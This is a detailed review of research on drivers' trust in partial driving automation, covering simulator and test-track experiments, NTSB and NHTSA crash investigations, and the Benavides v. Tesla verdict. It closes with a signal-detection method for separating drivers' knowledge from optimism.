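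Ebinger and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration because trust followed the car's performance over time. They consider the slow return of trust a drawback, since drivers miss out on the benefits of automation in the meantime. That is reasonable if the swerves were a passing fault, but the drivers had no way of knowing whether they were. When a car has left its lane twice in a few minutes, its driver has good reason to keep watching, even after about 11 minutes of smooth driving. The researchers did not test the drivers' mental models, so it is unclear whether the drivers had worked out when the car was likely to swerve or had simply calmed down.

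Trust has also recovered after failures outside this simulator. Aldugom and colleagues cite two older studies by Rudin-Brown and others in which trust in ACC rose with experience even though the system sometimes failed. A swerve into the next lane is also hard to miss, but when ACC does not respond to a stopped vehicle, the driver may notice nothing unusual until there is little room left to brake.

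### Counting kinds of situation

Walker and colleagues argue in their 2023 review that experience should be counted in kinds of situation, although carmakers and researchers often describe it in kilometres or hours. A driver who has spent 10,000 km on wide motorway curves is still inexperienced, because she has only watched lane centring do one thing and her mental model rests on a narrow range of cases.

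A simulator study gives this argument some support. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), 16 novices made four drives with ACC, about a week apart. Each drive contained five events. Three involved fairly common system limits, such as fog or a line of slow traffic, and were the same for everyone. The other two were harmless for half the drivers, such as a row of billboards. The rest faced rarer limits, including a lead vehicle that suddenly changed lanes to pass a stopped truck.

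The drivers who met the rare limits knew more about ACC, averaging 8.1 on a scale from −30 to 15, compared with 5.8 for the others. They also trusted it less, with an average rating of 3.6 compared with 4.7. The other group needed all four drives to learn as much as this group knew after one. But the group with the rare limits also met five limits per drive instead of three, so the number of encounters may have mattered more than their variety. Although these drivers knew more, they switched ACC off less often, in 16% of the common limit events compared with 26% in the other group.

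Drivers can't experience every kind of situation, so they also have to generalise from the ones they have met. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) reports signs of this among 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry. Each employee took part in a session with two Level 2 cars, which were 2016 models from Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo, driving for about 20 minutes and also riding as a passenger. They rated how far they trusted such a car to handle 12 situations, on a scale from 1 to 5, before the session, just after it and two weeks later.

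Their trust rose in two situations that the cars handled well, and fell in five others:

- For following traffic within a lane, average trust rose from 4.2 to 4.6. For a vehicle ahead that brakes hard, it rose from 3.5 to 4.0.
- For motorway curves, it fell from 3.6 to 2.8. Most drivers had seen their car stray out of its lane on a bend.
- For a deer crossing the road, it fell from 2.7 to 2.2, although nobody had met a deer.
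- It also fell for heavy rain, a lane that ends and driving at night. (The result for rain is weak, because it missed the study's own threshold on the first of two statistical tests.)

Most of these changes remained two weeks later. On the whole, the drivers' trust better matched what the cars could do, even in some situations the drivers had not experienced.

This seems to conflict with the 2015 study, in which drivers gradually forgot limits they never encountered. But the Dutch drivers' session opened with a presentation on partial automation, and an expert sat beside them and explained the car's functions. No group heard the explanations without driving, so the improvement may have come more from the expert than from the driving. Alternatively, seeing a car drift out of its lane may have made people warier of anything that looked difficult. In these cars, that wariness would be justified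 for deer, but less clearly for driving at night, which the study did not test.

Counting situations also requires a way to tell them apart. Walker and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 review that there is no agreement on what a "situation" is from the driver's point of view, including when it begins and ends and when two situations are similar. For the software, a car it tracked to a standstill may be a different situation from one that was already stationary. A driver who has watched ACC stop behind other cars in a hundred queues may still reasonably think she has seen it deal with stopped vehicles.

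A finer division soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark or whether the road bends, produce 1,024 combinations. The most useful division would follow the system's actual limits, but a driver could use it only if they already knew those limits.

The problem may grow as cars gain abilities that have little to do with driving. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats it as an open question whether experience with one capability gives people accurate expectations of another. It raises the possibility that a good conversation with the car's assistant after a failed manoeuvre could restore a driver's acceptance before the car's driving has improved.

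## How does a wrong expectation lead to a late response?

A driver who expects the car to brake for a stopped vehicle may wait for it to do so and realise too late that it won't. The best evidence comes from a Swedish test track, where more than a quarter of drivers hit an object they were looking at. Experiments with adaptive cruise control also link poor mental models to late responses. The role of trust is less certain, and inattention probably explains part of the delay.

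### Thirty minutes of near-faultless driving

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a 2016 Volvo XC90 with special software that kept the car in its lane and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. Two researchers rode along, one as a backup driver.

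After half an hour, the car came to an object in its lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could first see it from a crest about 11 seconds away. The lead car then hid the object again until swerving around it, which left drivers about three seconds, or 60 metres, to respond.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instruction | Reminders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short briefing | None | The car braked by itself, and 6 drivers steered |
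| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual | To watch the road | 5 drivers crashed (31%) |
| 3 | 60 | 30-minute class with videos | To watch the road, and for half the drivers also to hold the wheel | 16 drivers crashed (27%) |

In the first experiment, the researchers told drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole route, but asked them to supervise it. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time. One looked at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the dummy car appeared. Only one driver steered before the car began to brake.

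In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The manual in the second required drivers to supervise continuously, as in normal driving, and a message appeared if they looked away for too long. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not intervene. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag, so the drift had evidently not prepared all of them for a different kind of failure.

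The third experiment gave drivers more explicit instruction. The class covered a case in which the system fails to detect an obstacle and the driver has to brake or steer around it. Most drivers took the class between one day and two weeks before the test. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel still crashed, as did seven of the 30 who did not have to.

These results don't show how much the instruction helped, because no uninstructed group faced an object that the car did not respond to. The first experiment doesn't provide this comparison, because its car braked two seconds before it would have hit the object, when most drivers in the third experiment had not yet begun to steer. The study also had no group driving manually, so it is unclear how many people would have hit the object without automation.

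### Eyes on the object

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up analysis, found that all but one of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments kept their eyes on the road in the last two seconds, so looking away does not adequately explain the 21 crashes. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on group were also holding the wheel. They could see the object and were in a position to steer, which suggests that they did not think they needed to.

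Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking at first that the car "might handle this". Others pointed out that the car had driven well until then. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up during the drive may override what drivers learned in training.

In a later analysis of the interviews by Gustavsson and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them about its limits. Drivers can therefore learn about a limit and still expect the car to cope. The figure for the drivers who avoided the object is unclear. Pipkorn and colleagues write that 74% of them "did expect or were uncertain about" the car's intervention, but they contrast these drivers with those who crashed, which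 makes sense only if a "not" is missing. If the sentence is correct as printed, the two groups differed much less in what they expected.

Attention still played some part. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the others. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed in the two experiments said they hadn't noticed the object until the lead car swerved, although their eyes had been on the road when it first came into view. They may have looked at it without taking it in. Victor and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it more likely that the drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly.

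### The last eight seconds

Pipkorn and colleagues used video of the 76 drivers to time each step of the response. They then compared the drivers by trust, using each driver's rating after the event, from 1 to 7, of how far they had trusted the car to handle the object. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. None of the 26 low-trust drivers or the four in between crashed.

| Median time before reaching the object | Low trust | High trust |
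|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Hands on the wheel (drivers whose hands were off it) | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Start of steering | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

The two groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers took hold of the wheel and steered later. At 70 km/h, they travelled about 16 metres during their delay in steering, which left them about 21 metres from the object. Only four low-trust drivers and one high-trust driver tried to brake. Of the drivers who crashed, none braked, about half steered, and a third never touched the wheel.

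Another comparison suggests that noticing was not the main problem. In the third experiment, drivers showed surprise at the dummy car two seconds earlier than at the smaller garbage bag, but they did not steer significantly earlier. Having to hold the wheel did not significantly change when they steered either.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the delay arises because drivers respond to a mismatch between what they see and what they expect. As a car approaches an object, the object's image expands in the driver's view. If the object has width *W* and the car is at distance *D* and speed *v*, the image fills an angle of about *W*/*D*, which grows at about *Wv*/*D*². Drivers who don't expect the car to brake act on this growth, while those who do expect it to brake accept more growth, since the image should expand for a moment before the car slows down. In the experiment, the growth rate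 roughly tripled between the point where the median low-trust driver steered and the point where the median high-trust driver did. The explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly.

It also doesn't explain why 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Those drivers showed surprise earlier than the ones who crashed, although the difference was not significant at the study's strict threshold (*p* = 0.028 against 0.01). Perhaps high trust left all these drivers little time to respond, and those who crashed noticed the object too slowly to respond in that time.

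Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the trust ratings, which is that drivers gave them after they knew what had happened. Drivers who did nothing had a reason to say they had trusted the car, and those who grabbed the wheel had a reason to say they hadn't. This may partly explain why no driver who crashed reported low trust. In addition, only one person coded the videos, and identifying the moment of surprise requires judgement.

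### What drivers know about ACC

Comparing drivers who know different amounts before anything goes wrong is a more direct way to study the effect of a mental model. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020) compared 78 drivers using ACC in a simulator. All learned how to switch on and adjust the system, but only half received detailed information about its functions and limits. Before driving, the better-informed group scored 93% on a test of their mental models, and the other group scored 66%.

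ACC did not respond in three of the events: a slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a vehicle ahead that was off-centre in the lane. Among drivers who switched ACC off, those with weak mental models did so later in all three events and came much closer to the obstacle. Drivers with weak mental models also had more collisions, though there were few overall. Drivers with higher test scores tended to respond faster.

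Knowledge had less effect on whether drivers stepped in at all. The two groups were equally likely to switch ACC off for the work zone and the off-centre vehicle, but not for the motorcycle. For a slow vehicle that ACC did detect, drivers with strong mental models were more likely to switch it off, although their car was already slowing down. Those who switched it off were equally fast in both groups.

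This pattern suggests that knowledge did more than make drivers generally alert. If greater alertness were the only effect, the better-informed drivers should also have responded faster to the vehicle that ACC detected. But they did switch ACC off more often in that event, so some of their advantage may have come from caution. The researchers also didn't assign drivers to groups purely at random, but partly based on a screening questionnaire that asked about their previous ACC experience.

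A driver can also have a weak mental model without over-trusting the system. *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance*, the journal version of the study by Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, attributes the slow responses to uncertainty about what ACC would do. A driver who trusts ACC too much and is sure it will brake for a motorcycle may wait to see what happens, but so may a driver who has no idea whether it will brake.

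Some effects of drivers' knowledge may also fade with use. Benson, But and colleagues, in *Advanced vehicle technology*, examined how the accuracy of drivers' mental models affected how they operated ACC, and found that some differences between drivers with strong and weak models shrank as the drivers used the system more. This finding concerns everyday use, though, and is limited evidence about emergencies that drivers have never met.

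### An experiment in which trust made no difference

Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, also studied ACC but reached a different conclusion about trust. Their 26 participants, some of whom already used ACC, drove a simulator once with the system and once without it, a comparison with manual driving that the Swedish experiments lacked. Each time, they came upon a stationary vehicle in their lane on a motorway. The risk of collision was higher with ACC, both for its regular users and for people new to it.

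Among the regular users, the mental model of what ACC does in this situation had a large negative correlation with the safety margin they kept. Presumably, drivers who expected ACC to handle the situation came closer to the stopped vehicle. Trust in ACC had no effect on drivers' behavior. After the failure, their mental models became more accurate, but their trust did not change.

The result is weak evidence that trust has no effect, because the sample was so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate one. With 26 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 13 it has to reach about 0.55.

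The conflict with the Swedish results may also arise because the researchers meant different things by trust. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues related behaviour to trust in ACC as a system. Pipkorn and colleagues used ratings of trust in the car to handle one particular obstacle, and such trust is hard to tell apart from a belief that the car will handle it. If so, both studies support the conclusion that a driver's expectation about a specific situation predicts her response, while a favourable opinion of the system in general may not.

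### From belief to trust to behaviour

The evidence for the steps that are supposed to lead from a false belief to a late response is uneven.

**From belief to trust.** Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tried to change drivers' expectations. They told 96 drivers that the steering system of a modified 2015 Infiniti Q50 was either highly capable or fairly limited, regardless of its actual capability. The description had no significant effect on trust ratings, which rose in all groups during the four-hour session and did not fall significantly after a surprise event. Trust was also unchanged in the 2015 ACC study. Together, these results suggest that specific information has little effect on general trust. But the two descriptions differed by only a few phrases, such as whether drivers would "likely"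 need to intervene or only "in rare circumstances", so a stronger contrast might have had more effect.

The Swedish experiments show a strong association between trust and behaviour, but participants rated their trust afterwards. An experiment can avoid this problem by setting trust in advance. Pipkorn and colleagues cite Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), who manipulated trust through the way they introduced the automation and found that high trust led to more collisions. This makes a causal effect more plausible.

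The link from belief to behaviour has the best support. The 2020 simulator study and Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues both connect a driver's mental model to her response without needing trust as an intermediate step. Russell and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception. Drivers who had heard that the steering was highly capable had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time just before the surprise event, but did not respond significantly later.

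That exception is of limited relevance because the description of the steering mattered only for the half of the drivers who experienced a lane departure. The other half saw the car ahead swerve to reveal a vehicle that had slowed from 40 to 20 mph. The ACC, which was the same in every group, could slow the car in this event. Several of these drivers watched attentively without braking and later said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". They were right to think that it would slow down, but the same habit would be dangerous with a stopped vehicle on a fast road.

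A late response leaves less room to avoid a crash, but the harm depends on the situation. Over half of the high-trust drivers in Sweden still avoided the object, perhaps because they could steer into the empty next lane. That might not be possible on a busy motorway.

### Vigilance, boredom and knowing misuse

People are poor at watching for rare events, whether or not they trust the automation. Their vigilance tends to decline over time, so a driver may notice a hazard late simply because the last half hour was uneventful.

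*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for this from the Swedish experiments. The researchers examined the whole drive for 54 of the drivers and found three signs that someone was more likely to crash later: looking too little at the road ahead, staring at it too fixedly, and reacting slowly to reminders to pay attention. An algorithm combining these signs distinguished the crashers from the other drivers very well, but they developed it on a small group and it might do worse on new drivers. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, about 70% of the crashers had paid little visual attention to the road.

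So the drivers who crashed were already behaving differently well before the object appeared. Declining vigilance could explain this, but so could over-trust, because a driver who thinks the car can cope has less reason to watch the road. Of the signs, a fixed stare may best fit declining vigilance, since it suggests that the driver's mind has wandered while her eyes stayed on the road.

Research on hands-off Level 2 driving gives mixed evidence on whether drivers respond late because they watch the road less. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises evidence that drivers' gaze becomes more scattered, and that they attend less to the centre of the road and glance less often at places that matter for safety. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found no consistent effect of automation on how soon drivers first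 looked at a hazard, but drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than in manual driving. Expectation explains a delay between looking and acting more easily than a failure to watch does, although a driver can also look at something without thinking about it.

Boredom is a related explanation. In Sweden, drivers spent 30 minutes behind the same car on a mostly forested track. Hardly anyone talked to them, and in at least the first experiment they couldn't use a phone. Three of the 30 drivers in that experiment reported extreme sleepiness, but only two of the 76 in the later experiments did, so sleepiness can't explain 21 crashes. Milder boredom might still have slowed people down. On the road, bored drivers also look for something else to do. One Tesla user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel because of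 music or a phone call, which can happen without any mistaken belief about what the car can do.

Other drivers know the rules but break them. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* describes interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Some knowingly went against the intended use, and participants reported that the hands-on-wheel check was easy to get around. Others used the systems in unsafe conditions because they were inexperienced or unsure of the limits, and better information might help them.

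When drivers knowingly misuse a system, the reason may also have little to do with automation. In the study by Russell and colleagues, 87 of the 96 participants admitted that, at least once a month, they did something at the wheel that was unrelated to driving. An earlier study by the same group, of drivers in ordinary traffic, found phone use and similar behaviour whether drivers had both support systems on, one of them, or neither. Texting at the wheel is risky, but it is poor evidence that a driver over-trusts her car's automation if she would text in any car.

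Being in an experiment can itself lead drivers to respond late or not at all. Two of the five drivers who hit the garbage bag in the second Swedish experiment said they had actively decided not to intervene. Some drivers who crashed remarked that it was a controlled test and that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, so they may have trusted the researchers more than the car.

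### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true of the same driver, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Which hazards get a late response? | What should shorten the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Those the driver expects the car to handle | Changing what she expects the car to do |
| Declining vigilance | Most kinds, and more so as the drive goes on | Shorter periods of supervision |
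| Boredom | Most kinds, especially on monotonous roads | A more engaging task or road |
| Knowing misuse | Any that appear while she is doing something else | Stricter enforcement, even if her beliefs stay the same |

The most useful evidence would be each driver's expectation, recorded before the outcome was known. A researcher could freeze a simulator just as the obstacle appears, ask the driver what the car is about to do, and then resume the simulation. If over-trust causes late responses, drivers who answer "brake" should respond late and those who answer "nothing" should respond promptly. If both groups are equally slow, poor vigilance is the better explanation. Crash investigators can rarely ask drivers what they expected, and when they can, the drivers already know the outcome, which is the same flaw as in the Swedish trust ratings.

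An experiment could also vary the expectation and the length of the drive separately, with a group driving manually for comparison. Each driver should face one hazard that the car handles and another that it doesn't, because if over-trust causes the delay, the delay should depend on what the driver believes the car will do about each hazard. The 2020 simulator study came closest to this design, and its results favour expectation as the explanation, but it did not vary how long people had been supervising.

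Such an experiment would need many drivers, because each can be properly surprised only once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 28% to 14%, it would need about 130 drivers in each group. The groups in the second and third Swedish experiments had 15 or 16, so a countermeasure that halved the number of crashes could easily have appeared to have no effect. Comparing response times would require fewer drivers, because response times also distinguish a driver who steers in good time from one who narrowly avoids a crash.

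## What have crash investigations found?

Crash investigators usually have to infer a driver's expectations from logs, wreckage and sometimes an interview. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes every partial automation crash the agency has investigated at least partly to overreliance on the automation. Evidence that a driver misunderstood a system limit is much rarer. Of the four crashes in the table, only the last, which led to a lawsuit, provides such evidence.

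| Crash | What the driver was doing | Evidence of the driver's beliefs | False belief about a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston, 2016 | Rarely touching the wheel | None, because the driver died | Not documented |
| Ford, San Antonio, 2024 | Looking at the navigation screen | Brief statements to police and Ford | Not documented |
| Ford, Philadelphia, 2024 | Probably using a phone, while drunk | A remark to police | Not documented |
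| Tesla, *Benavides* lawsuit | Reaching for a dropped phone | Testimony in court | Yes, by his own account |

### The early Tesla crashes

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

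Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on Autopilot. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

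Nobody knows whether this driver thought the car would brake for a crossing truck or never considered the possibility. He drove with his hands off the wheel, which is consistent with either.

The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about a Tesla that went under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, and also cited Tesla's failure to restrict the system to the conditions it was meant for. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone, which the NTSB calls a clear example of intentional misuse. A driver who plays a game may trust the car completely, or may know the risk and play anyway.

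### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

The car was travelling faster than the speed at which Ford's adaptive cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles (65 mph according to the NTSB, 62 mph according to NHTSA). Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without this cut-off, but it didn't detect a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle at such speeds at night.

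The road was straight and lit, so the driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. A camera recorded where he looked during the last five seconds. He spent four seconds looking at the centre screen, in three glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds. In between, he looked at the road for 0.4 seconds at most.

Ford's monitoring system classified the driver as attentive. It warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. It had warned this driver twice in the half minute before the crash.

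The driver told police he had been following directions to a charging station. He said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford he had definitely been paying attention to the road, and he declined through his lawyer to speak to the NTSB.

The NTSB still concluded that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. It noted that he had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford after the crash.

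This is weak evidence that he knew about the limit that mattered. In the AAA Foundation's six-month study of new owners, about half still had weak knowledge of ACC at the end. Ford's manual also omits the 65 mph cut-off. According to the manual, emergency braking operates up to the car's top speed, even for stationary vehicles, but may perform worse at night. The NTSB calls this information "somewhat conflicting". An owner could read the manual carefully and still expect the car to brake.

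The NTSB determined that the probable cause was driver distraction, likely by the navigation system, that resulted from overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the road, which may have been due to its driver's intoxication.

### Philadelphia

A week later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode drove at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia. A Hyundai driver had stopped there to help the driver of a disabled Toyota. The Mach-E hit the Hyundai and pushed it into the Toyota. The Hyundai and Toyota drivers both died. The Mach-E's sensors registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence score of 0. Emergency braking requires a score of 5.

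The Ford's driver was 23. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. The camera classified her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. Based on the camera data alone, she would resemble the drivers on the Swedish test track who watched the object and waited for the car to act.

But the camera also took a photograph two seconds before the crash that shows her holding what looks like a phone. Investigators sat a person in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The monitoring system consistently classified him as watching the road. The most likely explanation of the crash is therefore that she was looking at her phone.

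The driver told police the car had been in "auto drive" mode and that she had been going no faster than 64 mph. "Auto drive" could mean she thought the car was driving itself, or just be a loose name for BlueCruise. The NTSB did not interview her and could not establish how familiar she was with the system. The registered owner was someone else with the same surname.

The NTSB states in its analysis that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either BlueCruise crash or in the partial automation crashes it investigated earlier. It gives no evidence for this in the Philadelphia case. The NTSB is more careful in its formal findings, where it rules out the driver's experience as a factor only in San Antonio.

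The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction caused by her overreliance on driving automation and misuse of it. It also cited her speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise operate far above the speed limit. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported before the NTSB's March 2026 hearing that the case had no trial date.

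### Overreliance without over-trust

The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it is not designed for. A driver who reads a map for too long with BlueCruise on meets this definition, whatever she believes about the car. The NTSB's findings are therefore good evidence of inappropriate reliance, but they don't show that the drivers trusted the car too much.

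The automation probably played some part in the San Antonio driver's distraction, though he might have looked at the map just as often without it. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving with partial automation on than when driving manually. But his belief about the system may have been correct. BlueCruise does keep the car in its lane while the driver looks away, and he may have gambled that nothing would be in the way.

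The NTSB also has little need to settle this question. It investigates to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. After the BlueCruise crashes, it recommended that Ford's monitoring system detect repeated short glances away from the road and phones held in the driver's line of sight. These changes could help both drivers who over-trust the car and those who are merely distracted.

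### A driver who said what he believed

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the clearest evidence of a false belief. George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone. While looking for it on the floor, he ran a stop sign at 65 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her companion.

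McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Michigan Public, 2025). He said he had believed that the car would warn him and brake if it detected something in front of it, but he was wrong on this occasion.

Like the Swedish trust ratings, his testimony came after he knew what had happened. He had already settled the victims' separate case against him, so he had less money at stake, but he still had a reason to present himself as too trusting rather than careless. It is also unclear how much the belief affected what he did. He might have left the phone on the floor if he had expected no help from the car, or he might have reached for it without thinking.

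In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It found that a defect in Autopilot and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Neither finding establishes what McGee believed. The award included $200 million in punitive damages, which concerned Tesla's state of mind rather than McGee's. WSHB, a firm that writes from the defence side, explains that the judge let the jury consider them because Tesla's marketing, design choices and warnings could show that it had consciously disregarded known risks.

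An earlier jury in Los Angeles sided with Tesla in April 2023. Jurors said afterwards that they blamed distraction because Tesla had warned drivers about the system, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. But the Swedish experiments showed that a warning is poor evidence of what a driver believed.

Testimony like McGee's is likely to remain rare. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School. Drivers who survive have little reason to take Tesla to trial, because in most states they would recover nothing if a jury held them 67% responsible.

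### NHTSA's investigations and recalls

NHTSA investigates defects and can require a recall. After the Williston crash, it examined Autopilot and emergency braking in 43,781 Teslas but closed the case at the preliminary stage. The largest recall over driver engagement came in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla added warnings through a software update, and in April 2024 NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate.

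In September 2026, a House Democrat urged NHTSA to act on drivers who sleep while using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). NHTSA's investigation of BlueCruise was still open in March 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026).

NHTSA's largest recent investigation mainly concerns the car's behavior. It began in October 2025 and covers 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, according to a Xinhua report published by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A count of red-light violations doesn't show whether drivers had expected the car to stop, though an attentive driver might have prevented some of the crashes.

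The United States also has no performance standard for systems that monitor drivers. The NTSB recommended in 2026 that NHTSA require effective monitoring in every new car with partial automation. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

### Gaps in the data

US carmakers do not have to record whether partial automation was on, what warnings it gave or whether it failed. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was active in either crash. In the San Antonio car, the module that should have stored images of the road and the system's detections saved nothing about the crash. In the Philadelphia car, the module saved only two seconds of data before impact. The NTSB therefore could not tell whether another car, which swerved around the stopped vehicles, had hidden them until just before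 the crash. NHTSA planned to consider a rule on recording such data but dropped the plan in 2025.

Crash counts are also unreliable. Manufacturers must report certain serious crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, but they can only report crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so the gap partly reflects how well each company detects crashes.

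The public sees even less of this information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe redactions in federal records that limit what outsiders can learn. Knowing that a system was on may not be enough to explain a crash, because the driver may have overridden it. In July 2026 the NTSB confirmed that this happened with Full Self-Driving in one fatal Tesla crash, according to Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

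Better recorders would fix some of these problems. They could record where a driver looked and when she touched the pedals, but not what she expected the car to do.

### Misuse that ends safely

Crash investigations miss most misuse of driving automation because most misuse doesn't end in a crash. In a 2025 study of everyday driving by Mueller and others, which the NTSB cites, drivers using hands-on systems received a warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. Nearly all of those lapses must have ended safely, so they would not appear in crash files.

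Crash investigations alone can't easily show whether a belief found among drivers who crashed is dangerous or merely common. Suppose investigators could show that 60% of the drivers who hit stopped vehicles had believed the car would brake. If 60% of comparable drivers who had not crashed believed the same, the belief would have no association with crashing. If only 30% of them did, the odds of crashing would be (0.6/0.4)/(0.3/0.7) = 3.5 times as high for drivers with the belief.

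The comparison group matters a great deal for this limit. If almost no ACC users know about the limit, as Llaneras found in 2007, nearly every driver who crashes will have been unaware of it, even if that lack of awareness has never caused a crash.

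## Do drivers who know more trust less?

Among people who have never used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance, those who know more about the systems tend to trust them slightly less. Surveys of people who already use the systems have not found this link. Their trust seems to depend more on how well they think they understand the systems than on how well they actually understand them.

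### Separating knowledge from optimism

A driver's share of correct answers on a knowledge test depends on both her sensitivity and her response bias. Sensitivity is her ability to tell what a system can do from what it can't. Response bias is her tendency to say that the system is capable whether or not it is. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure the two separately.

Suppose a test lists some things that ACC can do and some that it can't. The driver's hit rate *H* is the share of true capabilities she accepts, and her false-alarm rate *F* is the share of false ones she accepts. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity and bias are then:

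*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A driver who accepts false capabilities as readily as true ones has a *d′* of zero. Her *c* is negative if she leans towards calling the system capable and positive if she leans towards calling it incapable.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| True capabilities accepted | 80% | 40% |
| False capabilities accepted | 60% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
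| Bias (*c*) | −0.55 | +0.55 |

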